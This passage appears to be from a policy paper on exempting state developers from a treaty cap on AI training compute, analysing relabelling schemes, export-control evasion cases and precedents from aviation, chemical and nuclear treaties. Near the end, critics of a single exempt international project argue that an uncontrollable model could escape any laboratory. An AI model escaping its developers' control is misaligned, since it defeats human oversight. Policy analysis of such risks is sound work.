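A better rule would require state control from the moment a run passes the cap until it ends. Below the cap, the developer's status makes no difference. Under this rule, Company A's order would have come 46 days too late. A government with a sudden need could still take over a run in its first eleven days, before it passes the cap. The treaty would also need a rule on the weights, since Company A could otherwise sell the model to anyone else on day 117.

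Under any of these rules, Company A would welcome the kind of order that Anthropic resisted, and might well ask for one.

### Powers that nobody has used

The best argument for counting an unused power as control is that threats often work. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's observation that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result without invoking the law. If a developer changes its plans after a telephone call from the government, inspectors will find no order, and a test that counted only formal orders would miss the government's influence.

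Almost every government can compel companies in some emergency. If that power alone made a developer state-controlled, nearly all developers would be exempt from the cap. A developer's status would also change whenever the law granting the power lapsed or was renewed. American developers would have become private when the Defense Production Act lapsed in October 2025 and state-controlled again in November, even though their operations had not changed. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice likewise did not treat an unused threat as control.

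The exemption should therefore require an order that the government has actually issued and that specifies the training run. The other parties should learn of the order before the run passes the cap, so that a ministry cannot produce a secret letter later. Unused powers are still relevant to whether a government has breached the treaty. A government that knew about a private run above the cap and could lawfully have stopped it should have to answer for letting it continue.

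## Changing the named developer to gain an exemption

A company can also relabel its model, which means changing the model's official developer to gain or keep an exemption. Relabelling need not involve a lie, because the contracts can be genuine and the new developer can be a real institute, while the same engineers still train the same model for the same customers.

### Four ways to relabel a model

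The simplest way to gain the exemption is to move the training run to a state laboratory. Company A could sign a research agreement with the laboratory, lend it 200 engineers and let it submit the job to the cluster. The laboratory becomes the official developer and perhaps the engineers' temporary employer. The code, the data and the people who make the daily decisions stay the same. The model's eventual use also stays the same if Company A gets a copy of the weights.

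A company could sell a model's weights to a ministry in return for a long, exclusive licence to sell access to them, much as companies sometimes sell an office building and rent it back. The ministry would own the model, but the same company would still train it and sell access to it. If a treaty classified runs while they took place, a sale after training might not count, so a careful company would sell early. It could pause at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the cap, sell the unfinished model, and continue training it as the ministry's contractor. The ministry would then own the weights when the run passed the cap.

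A joint venture, such as the 51% state venture described earlier, changes which legal entity trains the model and who owns that entity. The engineers, chips and product can all still come from the company. Company A earns 92% of its revenue from customers other than the government, which weakens any claim that it works for the state, but a newly founded venture has no revenue to count against that claim.

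Finally, two developers can divide the training. Pre-training, the long first stage, gives a model its general abilities, and later training adapts it to particular tasks. Splitting these stages changes who finishes the model but not the total computation used to train it. A laboratory might finish a company's model, or it might pre-train a model above the cap and pass it to a company, whose own stage would be small enough to look harmless.

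The partners can even avoid passing on any weights by using distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a larger one. An exempt laboratory could train the large model with 10^27 FLOP, and Company A could then train a smaller model on the large model's outputs while staying below the cap.

### When relabelling pays

Let *V* be the value of the exemption to the developer and *C* the cost of restructuring. Other parties reverse the change with probability *p*, in which case the developer loses *V* and pays a penalty *F*. On average, relabelling pays when

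(1 − *p*)*V* − *pF* > *C*, or equivalently *p* < (*V* − *C*) / (*V* + *F*).

As an invented example, suppose *V* is $10 billion, *C* is $0.2 billion and *F* is $1 billion. Relabelling is then profitable as long as *p*, the chance of reversal, is below 9.8/11, or about 89%. A $1 billion penalty is plausible by present standards. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and 3% is about $1 billion for a company with a turnover of $33 billion. To deter the company, the penalty would have to be $9.6 billion if the chance of reversal were 50%, and $88 billion if it were 10%.

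Even this assumes that reversal takes back everything the developer gained, but it cannot undo a year of sales or erase what engineers learned from the model. If the developer keeps more than 12% of *V*, relabelling is profitable even when reversal is certain, because 12% is $1.2 billion, which is enough to cover the penalty and the restructuring.

The formula leaves out some costs that would discourage a company. Foreign customers may distrust a model that belongs to a ministry, and the ministry may use its new rights in ways the company did not expect. For some developers, *C* could be far more than $0.2 billion.

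But the problem is worse than the model implies when the developer's own government approves the change. That government would normally be the inspector most likely to find out, so if it is a partner instead, *p* is only the chance that other governments discover the arrangement and win the dispute. The government can also pay for the restructuring and waive the fine. If *C* and *F* are both zero, the developer gains from relabelling at any *p* below 100%. *V* may also increase, since the government probably wants the AI model for itself.

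Approval also makes the documents true, so the other parties can't expose a forged contract and have to argue that a genuine arrangement should not count.

### Renamed firms and the 50% rule

American export controls show how companies respond when a rule depends on who they are. These companies want to stay off a blacklist, but they would use similar methods to gain an exemption.

The Entity List, the American export blacklist, currently covers the entities it names and any units that are not legally distinct from them, such as branches (Arnold & Porter, *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). A separately registered subsidiary is therefore outside the restrictions unless the government lists it too.

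Washington blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023. Inspur's Californian operation then changed its name to Aivres but kept the same offices and staff, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The newspaper traced at least $5.6 billion of American technology that the group supplied to China between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of it was servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Aivres shipped through Southeast Asia. In late November, Haslam (2026) reported in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* that Nvidia was selling advanced chips to two Chinese-owned companies in California, one of which had changed its name after Washington blacklisted its parent.

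The Commerce Department had tried to close this gap in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*. The rule automatically extended the restrictions to any entity at least 50% owned by listed organisations. Indirect stakes counted, and stakes held by different listed firms were added together, so three firms with 20% each would be enough. An exporter who knew of a listed owner but could not determine its percentage had to apply for a licence, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. However, Mondaq's *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls With New 50 Percent Rule* notes that the rule did not apply to American entities owned by listed firms, so even while in force it would not by itself have restricted a Californian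 subsidiary like Aivres.

The affiliates rule was in effect for about six weeks. The United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 in exchange for Chinese concessions, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). It was due to return a year later, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return until 10 January 2027. At the same time, China announced that it would keep its own export controls on 16 American entities suspended for two more months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

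Meanwhile, officials have to list subsidiaries one at a time. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to add the Singapore company Megaspeed to the list, citing a risk that it would divert AI chips. The department had to name Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, separately, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

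A training exemption should multiply the ownership percentages along a chain of companies rather than copy the affiliates rule. If a listed firm owns half of one company, which owns half of another, that rule restricts both, although the listed firm's economic share of the second is only 25%. This caution is sensible in a blacklist. In an exemption, however, the same method would count a developer as the state's if a government owned half of a fund, which owned half of a holding company, which owned half of another, which owned half of the developer. The government's economic share of the developer would be only 6.25%, barely more than its stake in Company A.

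### Renting chips through another country

Companies can also get around an identity rule by changing what they buy. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) described how Chinese AI companies could, until November 2026, legally rent Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. The exporter had to consider the recipient of the chips, which was a data centre in a third country.

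Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows a data centre will provide significant computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The restriction covers computing provided "to or for" such a company, which should make it harder to use a friendly firm as the nominal customer. It also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive.

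The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 750 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, would reach the threshold, and they would need more than four years to reach the training cap in the running example. The threshold applies to the combined total of data centres that work as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several sites.

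Another part of the rule resembles an owner-based exemption. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. Some buyers will therefore want to appear US-based or US-owned. It is too early to know how many will try, or whether Chinese developers will move their headquarters to escape the main restriction. The rule also excludes commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, which gives customers a reason to describe other work as recommender systems.

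### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider responsible for a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name or trademark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies another company's model as the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, they use a third of the relevant threshold in EU rules, which is 10^25 FLOP for models that pose systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for others. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

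The threshold of a third of the original model's training compute equals a quarter of the total compute. Suppose Company A stops its run of 10^27 FLOP at 7.4 × 10^26 and a state laboratory does the remaining 2.6 × 10^26. The laboratory's part is 35% of the company's, so the laboratory would become the provider of the finished model. If it did only the last 5% of the run, it would not. Developers may be unable to measure the division precisely enough to settle cases as close as the first, since the guidelines accept estimates within a 30% margin of error.

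The EU uses the threshold to add a responsible party. Company A would still be responsible for any version it had put on the market itself. An exemption with the same threshold could remove a responsible party unless it covered only the laboratory's own stage of training, as with any divided run.

Drafters who adopt the threshold should also adopt the conditions attached to it. Work that someone does on the original provider's behalf counts as the provider's own, however much computing it takes, and the Commission considers control of the weights a potentially important factor in deciding who modified a model. When a developer builds on existing weights, the computing used to produce those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total. But the guidelines leave out the computing used to train the larger model in distillation, and a training cap should include it.

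Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, object more generally to rules based on the amount of computing used, which is easy to measure but often a poor guide to harm. A modification that takes little computing can still matter a great deal. For an exemption, though, a high threshold is the safer choice, because it stops a laboratory from claiming a company's model as its own after a week of adjustments.

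### Company A and Institute B under every test

The table applies the earlier tests to two planned runs, Company A's of 10^27 FLOP and Institute B's of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The last column gives one change that would exempt Company A's run or make it count as the state's.

| Test | Company A | Institute B | A change that would help Company A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusively military purpose (AI Act) | Probably not exempt | Not exempt on the known facts | Train a separate military model |
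| Purely governmental activity (EU Court of Justice) | Private | Private | Nationalise the company and remove all private partners |
| Acting on an authority's behalf (Council of Europe) | Depends on the contract | Depends on its mandate | Write the run into a contract |
| State organ or delegated authority | Private | Depends on its legal powers | Pass a law |
| State instructions or control | Private | Private unless officials direct the run | Issue instructions before the run |
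| Adoption after the run | State if the government adopts it | The same | Make a public statement |
| Public body (WTO) | Almost certainly private | Depends on national law | Grant authority by statute |
| State-owned enterprise (CPTPP, USMCA) | Private if the state's shares are ordinary | Outside the definition | Give the state shares with most of the votes |
| Special rights | Private | Private | Issue one share with a veto |
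| Mainly public money | Private (8%) | State (70%) | Replace most revenue with public money |
| Military-civil fusion contributor (US law) | Possibly state | Possibly state | Use a cluster that military-industrial planners set up |
| Most computing on government chips | Private (40%) | Private (40%) | Move just over 10% of the run |
| Government order for the run | Private | Private | Obtain an order before the run passes the cap |
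| Who decides on the run and gets the weights | Private | State only if a ministry decides and no partner gets the weights | Let the government order the run and take the only copy |

Company A is private under most of these tests, but the choice of test still seems to matter because the changes in the last column vary in difficulty. Eight of the fourteen need little more than a document, and a willing government could sign or pass most of those documents within weeks. Only a few would require the company to give up something it cares about, such as its independence, its customers or the model.

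Institute B's status varies more, although the institute itself is the same in every row. Its government could call it a state body when seeking an exemption and an independent charity when someone accused it of a breach, and could cite a respectable legal test for each position.

### Clauses against relabelling

One remedy is to base the exemption on who benefits from the model rather than who is named as its developer. Inspectors would check who gets the weights, who may sell access to them and who keeps the profits. A company could then no longer gain the exemption by selling the model and licensing it back, or by moving the run to an institute while still getting the model. This remedy also changes the incentives more than a fine does. If Company A could earn only a contractor's profit of $0.5 billion from the run, relabelling would become unprofitable at a 20% chance of reversal instead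 of 89%, with the same penalty.

Tax law offers a model for a broader anti-avoidance clause. Many tax treaties deny a benefit if obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. Under a similar clause, an arbitrator could ask whether Company A would have lent its engineers to the laboratory if there had been no cap. A long partnership would be good evidence that it would have, while one that began a month after the treaty took effect would probably not be. A tax authority applies such a clause to protect its own revenue, but a government that wants the larger model has no such motive, so the other parties or an independent arbitrator would have to make the decision. If the beneficiary remained unclear, the run should lose its exemption, much as an exporter had to seek a licence when it could not determine a listed owner's share.

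Joint responsibility would help when developers divide the work. Everyone who decides on the training run, does a substantial part of the training or receives the weights would count as a developer, and each would need its own exemption. The drafters would need to exclude ordinary suppliers of computing from this definition. The EU guidelines are looser about consortia and usually treat the coordinator as the provider. If a training agreement used that rule, companies could appoint a ministry as coordinator to gain an exemption.

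Companies can escape a blacklist such as the Entity List by renaming themselves. A fixed register of exempt developers would work better because a new name would not be exempt. A developer could still get around the register if an institute already on it agreed to act as host. The parties should therefore also register each large run, with its planned size, its cluster and everyone who will receive the weights. Early registration is practical because the AI Act already requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and the guidelines expect them to estimate the model's training compute before pre-training starts.

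Waiting periods make relabelling less valuable by delaying the exemption. Suppose an exemption takes effect a year after a developer changes hands, and the value of getting ahead halves every six months. *V* then falls from $10 billion to $2.5 billion, and relabelling pays only if the chance of reversal is below about 66%. With a three-year wait, it never pays. Under the AI Act's much milder delay, a provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a decision to designate its model as a systemic risk. But a patient company can restructure years ahead, while a government with a sudden military need has to wait.

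These clauses deter a government from helping with the relabelling only if the government itself has something to lose. In the remote-access rule, the United States says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in its export controls. A training agreement could suspend a government's right to register exempt runs after a proven case of relabelling, which would penalise it in proportion to how much it valued the exemption.

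The parties should put such clauses in the treaty itself. The affiliates rule was a reasonable attempt to look past company names to ownership, but Washington was able to trade it away within weeks because it could suspend the rule alone.

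## How treaties have separated exempt from covered activity

Clauses against relabelling make an exemption harder to abuse, but the parties still have to decide what it covers. Negotiators have faced a similar problem with aircraft, spacecraft, chemicals and nuclear material, which both governments and companies use. Ownership matters little in most of the resulting treaties. Some separate exempt from covered activity by use or by site, while others make no such distinction and hold governments responsible for what everyone in their territory does.

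### Aircraft

Article 3 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international aviation, applies the convention only to civil aircraft and classes aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948). The *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994), by the staff of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, concludes that an aircraft's status depends on its use. Its owner, operator and registration matter only as evidence of that use. The same airliner can therefore be a civil aircraft when it carries tourists and a state aircraft when an air force charters it to carry troops.

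Governments had earlier tried a technical test. The peace treaty with Germany after the First World War banned a German air force, so the victors needed to tell military aircraft from commercial ones. Three committees of experts met between 1919 and 1922. Each concluded that any measure that stopped civil aviation from being converted to military use would also hold it back. The victors' Supreme War Council insisted on rules anyway, and one committee produced nine, based on engine size, speed, load and similar criteria. Many civil aircraft soon counted as military under these rules, which fell out of use. A definition of military AI models based on their abilities would probably become outdated just as quickly.

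A test based on use leaves room for argument. ICAO lists eleven factors to weigh, including the cargo, the passengers, the crew and the secrecy of the flight. In October 1985 American aircraft forced an EgyptAir plane to land in Sicily because it was carrying people suspected of links to a cruise ship hijacking. The pilot considered it a civil charter flight, while the United States called it a state aircraft, citing the armed military personnel on board and the secrecy of the mission. Four months later Israel intercepted a Libyan airliner carrying Syrian officials and made a similar argument. Libya produced the plane's civil papers, and ICAO's governing council condemned Israel, although several members doubted that the aircraft was civil.

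In both cases, the intercepting government called the plane a state aircraft. That status is a disadvantage, because a state aircraft may not fly over another country without that country's permission. Governments therefore have little reason to claim it falsely. A training agreement could attach a similar disadvantage to its exemption, for example by barring exempt models from sale.

### Spacecraft and chemicals

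Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967 makes states responsible for national activities in space, whether carried on "by governmental agencies or by non-governmental entities", and requires them to authorise and continually supervise what private bodies do there. If an AI agreement had the same rule, a government would be responsible for training runs by the country's companies as well as by its army, and nobody would need to decide which of them were state developers.

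The clause came from a Soviet draft. The Soviet Union had first wanted to ban private space activity altogether, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), and the Americans accepted the clause with one small wording change. Some lawyers now argue that "national activities" means only activities attributable to the state under the general rules of attribution. On that reading, the treaty's other rules might not apply to purely private missions, and companies carry out about 70% of launches. The usual reading includes private missions and matches state practice. The results would probably be similar either way, according to the same article, because a government cannot lawfully authorise a company to do what the treaty forbids the government to do. Drafters of a training cap could avoid the dispute by mentioning private developers in the sentence that sets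 the limit.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each party promises never to develop, produce or use chemical weapons, and must also forbid "natural and legal persons" on its territory to do anything the convention forbids the party itself to do. The United States passed a law in 1998 to apply the convention to its companies, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft AI agreement with commentary on earlier treaties. Private chemical plants that handle listed substances above set amounts must declare their work, and inspectors can visit many of them.

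Toxic chemicals have legitimate uses, so the convention also contains a use test. It permits them for purposes such as industry, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, as long as the types and quantities fit the purpose. The quantity rule makes false claims harder to sustain, because nobody could plausibly say that a factory's 500 tonnes of nerve agent were for testing gas masks. Defence laboratories may use the most dangerous group of chemicals, but only in small amounts. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and it makes most of its supply at a single small facility open to inspectors.

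An AI agreement could give each government a similar allowance, such as one registered site and a yearly budget of FLOPs above the cap. If a ministry then relabelled Company A's run as its own, the run would use up computing that the government's army might want. The government would therefore have a reason to refuse the relabelling, which none of the tests applied to the two companies so far provides.

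### Nuclear material in military use

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 applies international safeguards to material in "all peaceful nuclear activities" of countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting records, cameras and inspections to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The treaty still allows these countries some military uses of nuclear material, such as powering submarines, and governments do not want foreign inspectors on board.

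The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a government remove nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than weapons. The government must tell the agency about the activity and confirm that it will not use the material for weapons or break an earlier promise of peaceful use. They then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The government must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but the agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. Australia and Brazil have both opened talks with the agency about using the procedure for planned nuclear-powered submarines.

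For a training run, the equivalent would be a notice of its size, site and dates, but not its purpose. The finished model would come under the ordinary rules if anyone moved it to civilian use. This would meet much of the demand for secrecy, but models are harder to account for than uranium. Missing uranium shows up in the accounts when a navy returns less than it should, but copying a model's weights for a company leaves the navy's own copy in place, so there is no shortfall to detect.

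The treaty gives five countries a much wider exemption because of who they are. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a nuclear explosive before 1 January 1967 (Squassoni, 2006, *India's Nuclear Separation Plan*, Congressional Research Service). Nobody can manipulate a cutoff date in the past, but a fixed date also cannot accommodate countries that tested later, such as India, which first tested a device in 1974.

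### India's separation plan

India never joined the NPT. Its 1974 nuclear test reportedly used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor India had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and from 1992 the group required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material unless the buyer was one of the five nuclear-weapon states. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that the United States would seek an exception to the export rules for India, and that India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civil ones under safeguards.

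In March 2006, India published its plan to separate its civil and military nuclear facilities. *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, explains that this was difficult because the weapons programme had grown out of research on nuclear power and remained part of "a larger undifferentiated programme". A facility could go on the civil list if it would have no strategic role after the separation, but the overriding test was whether safeguards on it would harm national security. India kept a facility off the list if it stood inside a larger strategic site, even if it did no strategic work itself. A reactor did not count as civil just because it supplied electricity to the public.

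| Facilities | India's decision |
|---|---|
| 22 thermal power reactors, built or under construction | 14 civil and under safeguards by 2014; 8 outside |
| Two fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use | Both outside |
| Research reactors | CIRUS to close in 2010; the fuel core of another, Apsara, to move and become available for safeguards |
| Fuel plants and stores | Some fuel-making facilities and two stores for spent fuel under safeguards; one reprocessing plant under safeguards part of the time |
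| Heavy water plants | Three civil, but without safeguards; three others left out |
| Nine research institutes | Civil, but "safeguards-irrelevant" |

The 14 civil reactors would raise the share of thermal power capacity under safeguards from 19% to 65%. But four of the 14 were already under safeguards and two were still under construction, so the plan's main addition was eight reactors of 220 megawatts each. The nine institutes included a cancer hospital and a mathematics institute, which lengthened the civil list but gave inspectors nothing to check.

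The ministry called the choice "solely an Indian determination", and India also kept the sole right to decide which future reactors were civil. Its choice was not entirely free, because the Bush administration would ask Congress for the exception only if the plan was "credible". American officials reportedly wanted the breeder reactors on the civil list, but India refused. The American officials also insisted that safeguards on the civil facilities be permanent, unlike the voluntary arrangements of the five nuclear-weapon states. India sent the plan to the agency in July 2008, according to the IAEA's *Communication dated 25 July 2008 received from the Permanent Mission of India* (2008), and the exporting countries granted the exception that September.

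The main criticism was that the plan would help India's weapons programme however many reactors it covered. India had little uranium. Squassoni reports that India's mill produced 220 tons of uranium concentrate a year, while the 13 reactors that ran on natural uranium needed 300. Each reactor that switched to imported fuel would save about 23 tons of Indian uranium a year. The first three or four to switch would only make up the shortage, but any further savings could go to weapons. Some critics concluded that the only way to prevent this was for India to stop producing weapons material. One of them, Robert Einhorn, thought the safeguards would be mainly symbolic unless that production ended. Indian officials replied that the agreement was meant to expand civil nuclear power, not to limit the weapons programme.

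Computing is just as easy to substitute. Suppose a defence ministry has an exempt cluster of 50,000 chips that spends half its time running finished models. If the ministry moves that work to rented commercial computers, the training the cluster can do in a year rises from about 8 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and inspectors would still find every chip where the ministry had declared it. A list of exempt facilities limits exempt work only if the agreement also limits how much computing those facilities can do.

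### AI drafts without an exemption for states

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before researchers know how to control it. Under Article IV of their draft, each party agrees not to carry out training runs above 10^24 FLOP and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. This limit is a hundredth of the cap in the running example and applies equally to an army laboratory and Company A. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

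A technical body can grant exceptions in advance for particular activities, such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, but either the United States or China can veto them. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It instead requires approval from two-thirds of a 15-member council, so no single country could block an exception. In both versions, other governments decide on an exception, whereas India drew up its own list.

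Under the 2025 draft, sensitive sites would still have to obey the cap, but they could have more automated checks and admit inspectors less often, because intelligence agencies and armed forces may not want foreigners in their data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might seem unfair to countries that face fuller inspections. This arrangement would satisfy a government that mainly fears exposure, but not one that wants a larger model than the cap allows.

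Such a government might refuse to sign or cheat, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Governments might more readily accept a cap that they expect to raise. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. Governments could then wait for a higher limit instead of demanding an exemption, though some would not if they thought a rival was ahead.

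### One exempt international project

Another group of proposals would cap training compute for everyone except a single international body. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, proposes a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP "except within MAGIC", the Multinational AGI Consortium. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe a highly secure facility, cut off from the internet, whose member states would share the benefits. It would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

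This exemption is based on ownership and covers only one owner, so the test is simple. It would be harder to apply to the looser versions that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest, in which the consortium could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories or could let outside researchers use its computers remotely through a "compute bank". If a national laboratory joined the network, or a company's engineers used the bank, the parties would again have to decide whose training run it was.

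Critics object that the danger does not depend on who trains the model. If nobody knows how to control a model of a certain size, it can escape from an international laboratory as easily as from a company or an army. They add that if models somewhat above the cap are clearly safe, governments will want them for their own projects, and if they are not clearly safe, the consortium should not train them either.

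Miotti replies that a single project could do its research without a race. It could stop without being overtaken, and governments would let it build more powerful systems only after seeing convincing evidence that it could do so safely. The dilemma also leaves out models that are too risky to build in a hurry but acceptable to build slowly under supervision. If such models exist, the danger depends partly on the developer's situation, though not on its name. This is a reasonable defence of one supervised project, but it does little to justify national exemptions, since several exempt governments could still race each other, each under its own supervision.

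The defence depends on the project stopping when it should, and there is no evidence that it would, because no such project exists. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether a worldwide ban is politically feasible. They admit that putting all the research in one place could slow it down, and that wide membership could conflict with security. Scher and colleagues put a globally monitored project later in the sequence, as one possible condition for eventually lifting the limits.

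### Five designs compared

The table scores five designs against the four requirements for a workable test. The owner test is the strict numerical one, which requires the state to hold majorities of the shares, votes and board appointments. The use test exempts military models, the third design exempts training at declared government sites, and the last exempts only developers named in the agreement.

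| Design | Parties can decide it | Stable during a run | Others can check it | Costly to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner test | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Use test | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Declared facilities | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |
| No exemption | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Named developers | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |

The use test works worst for AI models, although it has worked tolerably well for aircraft. Its main weakness is that one base model serves many uses. A model that plans an army's supply routes can also plan a supermarket's, and the two uses may look the same during training. Unlike uranium, which can't go into a bomb once a civil reactor has burned it, the same weights can serve an army and a million customers at once. Even a rule limited to exclusively military models, like the EU's, would take effect too late to stop the training.

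Declared facilities are easier to check, though companies can still train models inside shared facilities, and developers can move a half-finished training run in or out. Having no exemption removes the reason for relabelling. This option scores only fair for checking because inspectors would need some access to military sites, and lighter checks there would leave more doubt.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a precedent for a negotiated list by naming the warships its parties had to scrap. With a list of exempt developers, a private company like Company A would be exempt only if the other governments had agreed to it by name. Institute B might well be listed, so the list would still need the clauses against hosting a private partner's run. It would also need a quick procedure for changes, because treaty amendments can be slow. An amendment to the Chicago Convention takes effect only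 after at least two-thirds of the parties at the time of its adoption have ratified it. When ICAO wrote its study, one amendment from 1980 had 76 of the 98 ratifications it needed after 13 years.

The best case for an owner test is that governments could agree on it and administer it. Each could submit a list of its state developers, with their shareholders and directors, much as it already does under some trade agreements. Unlike a use test, this would not require it to reveal what a secret model was for, and unlike a list of facilities, it would not reveal where its chips were. Ministries, armies and wholly state-owned laboratories would be easy to classify, and they include most of the bodies that governments want to protect. A government that would never let foreign inspectors question its army about a model's purpose might still sign an agreement based only on who owned the laboratory.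 Even if the exemption let some state projects grow too large, the agreement would limit private developers in countries that might otherwise accept no limits.
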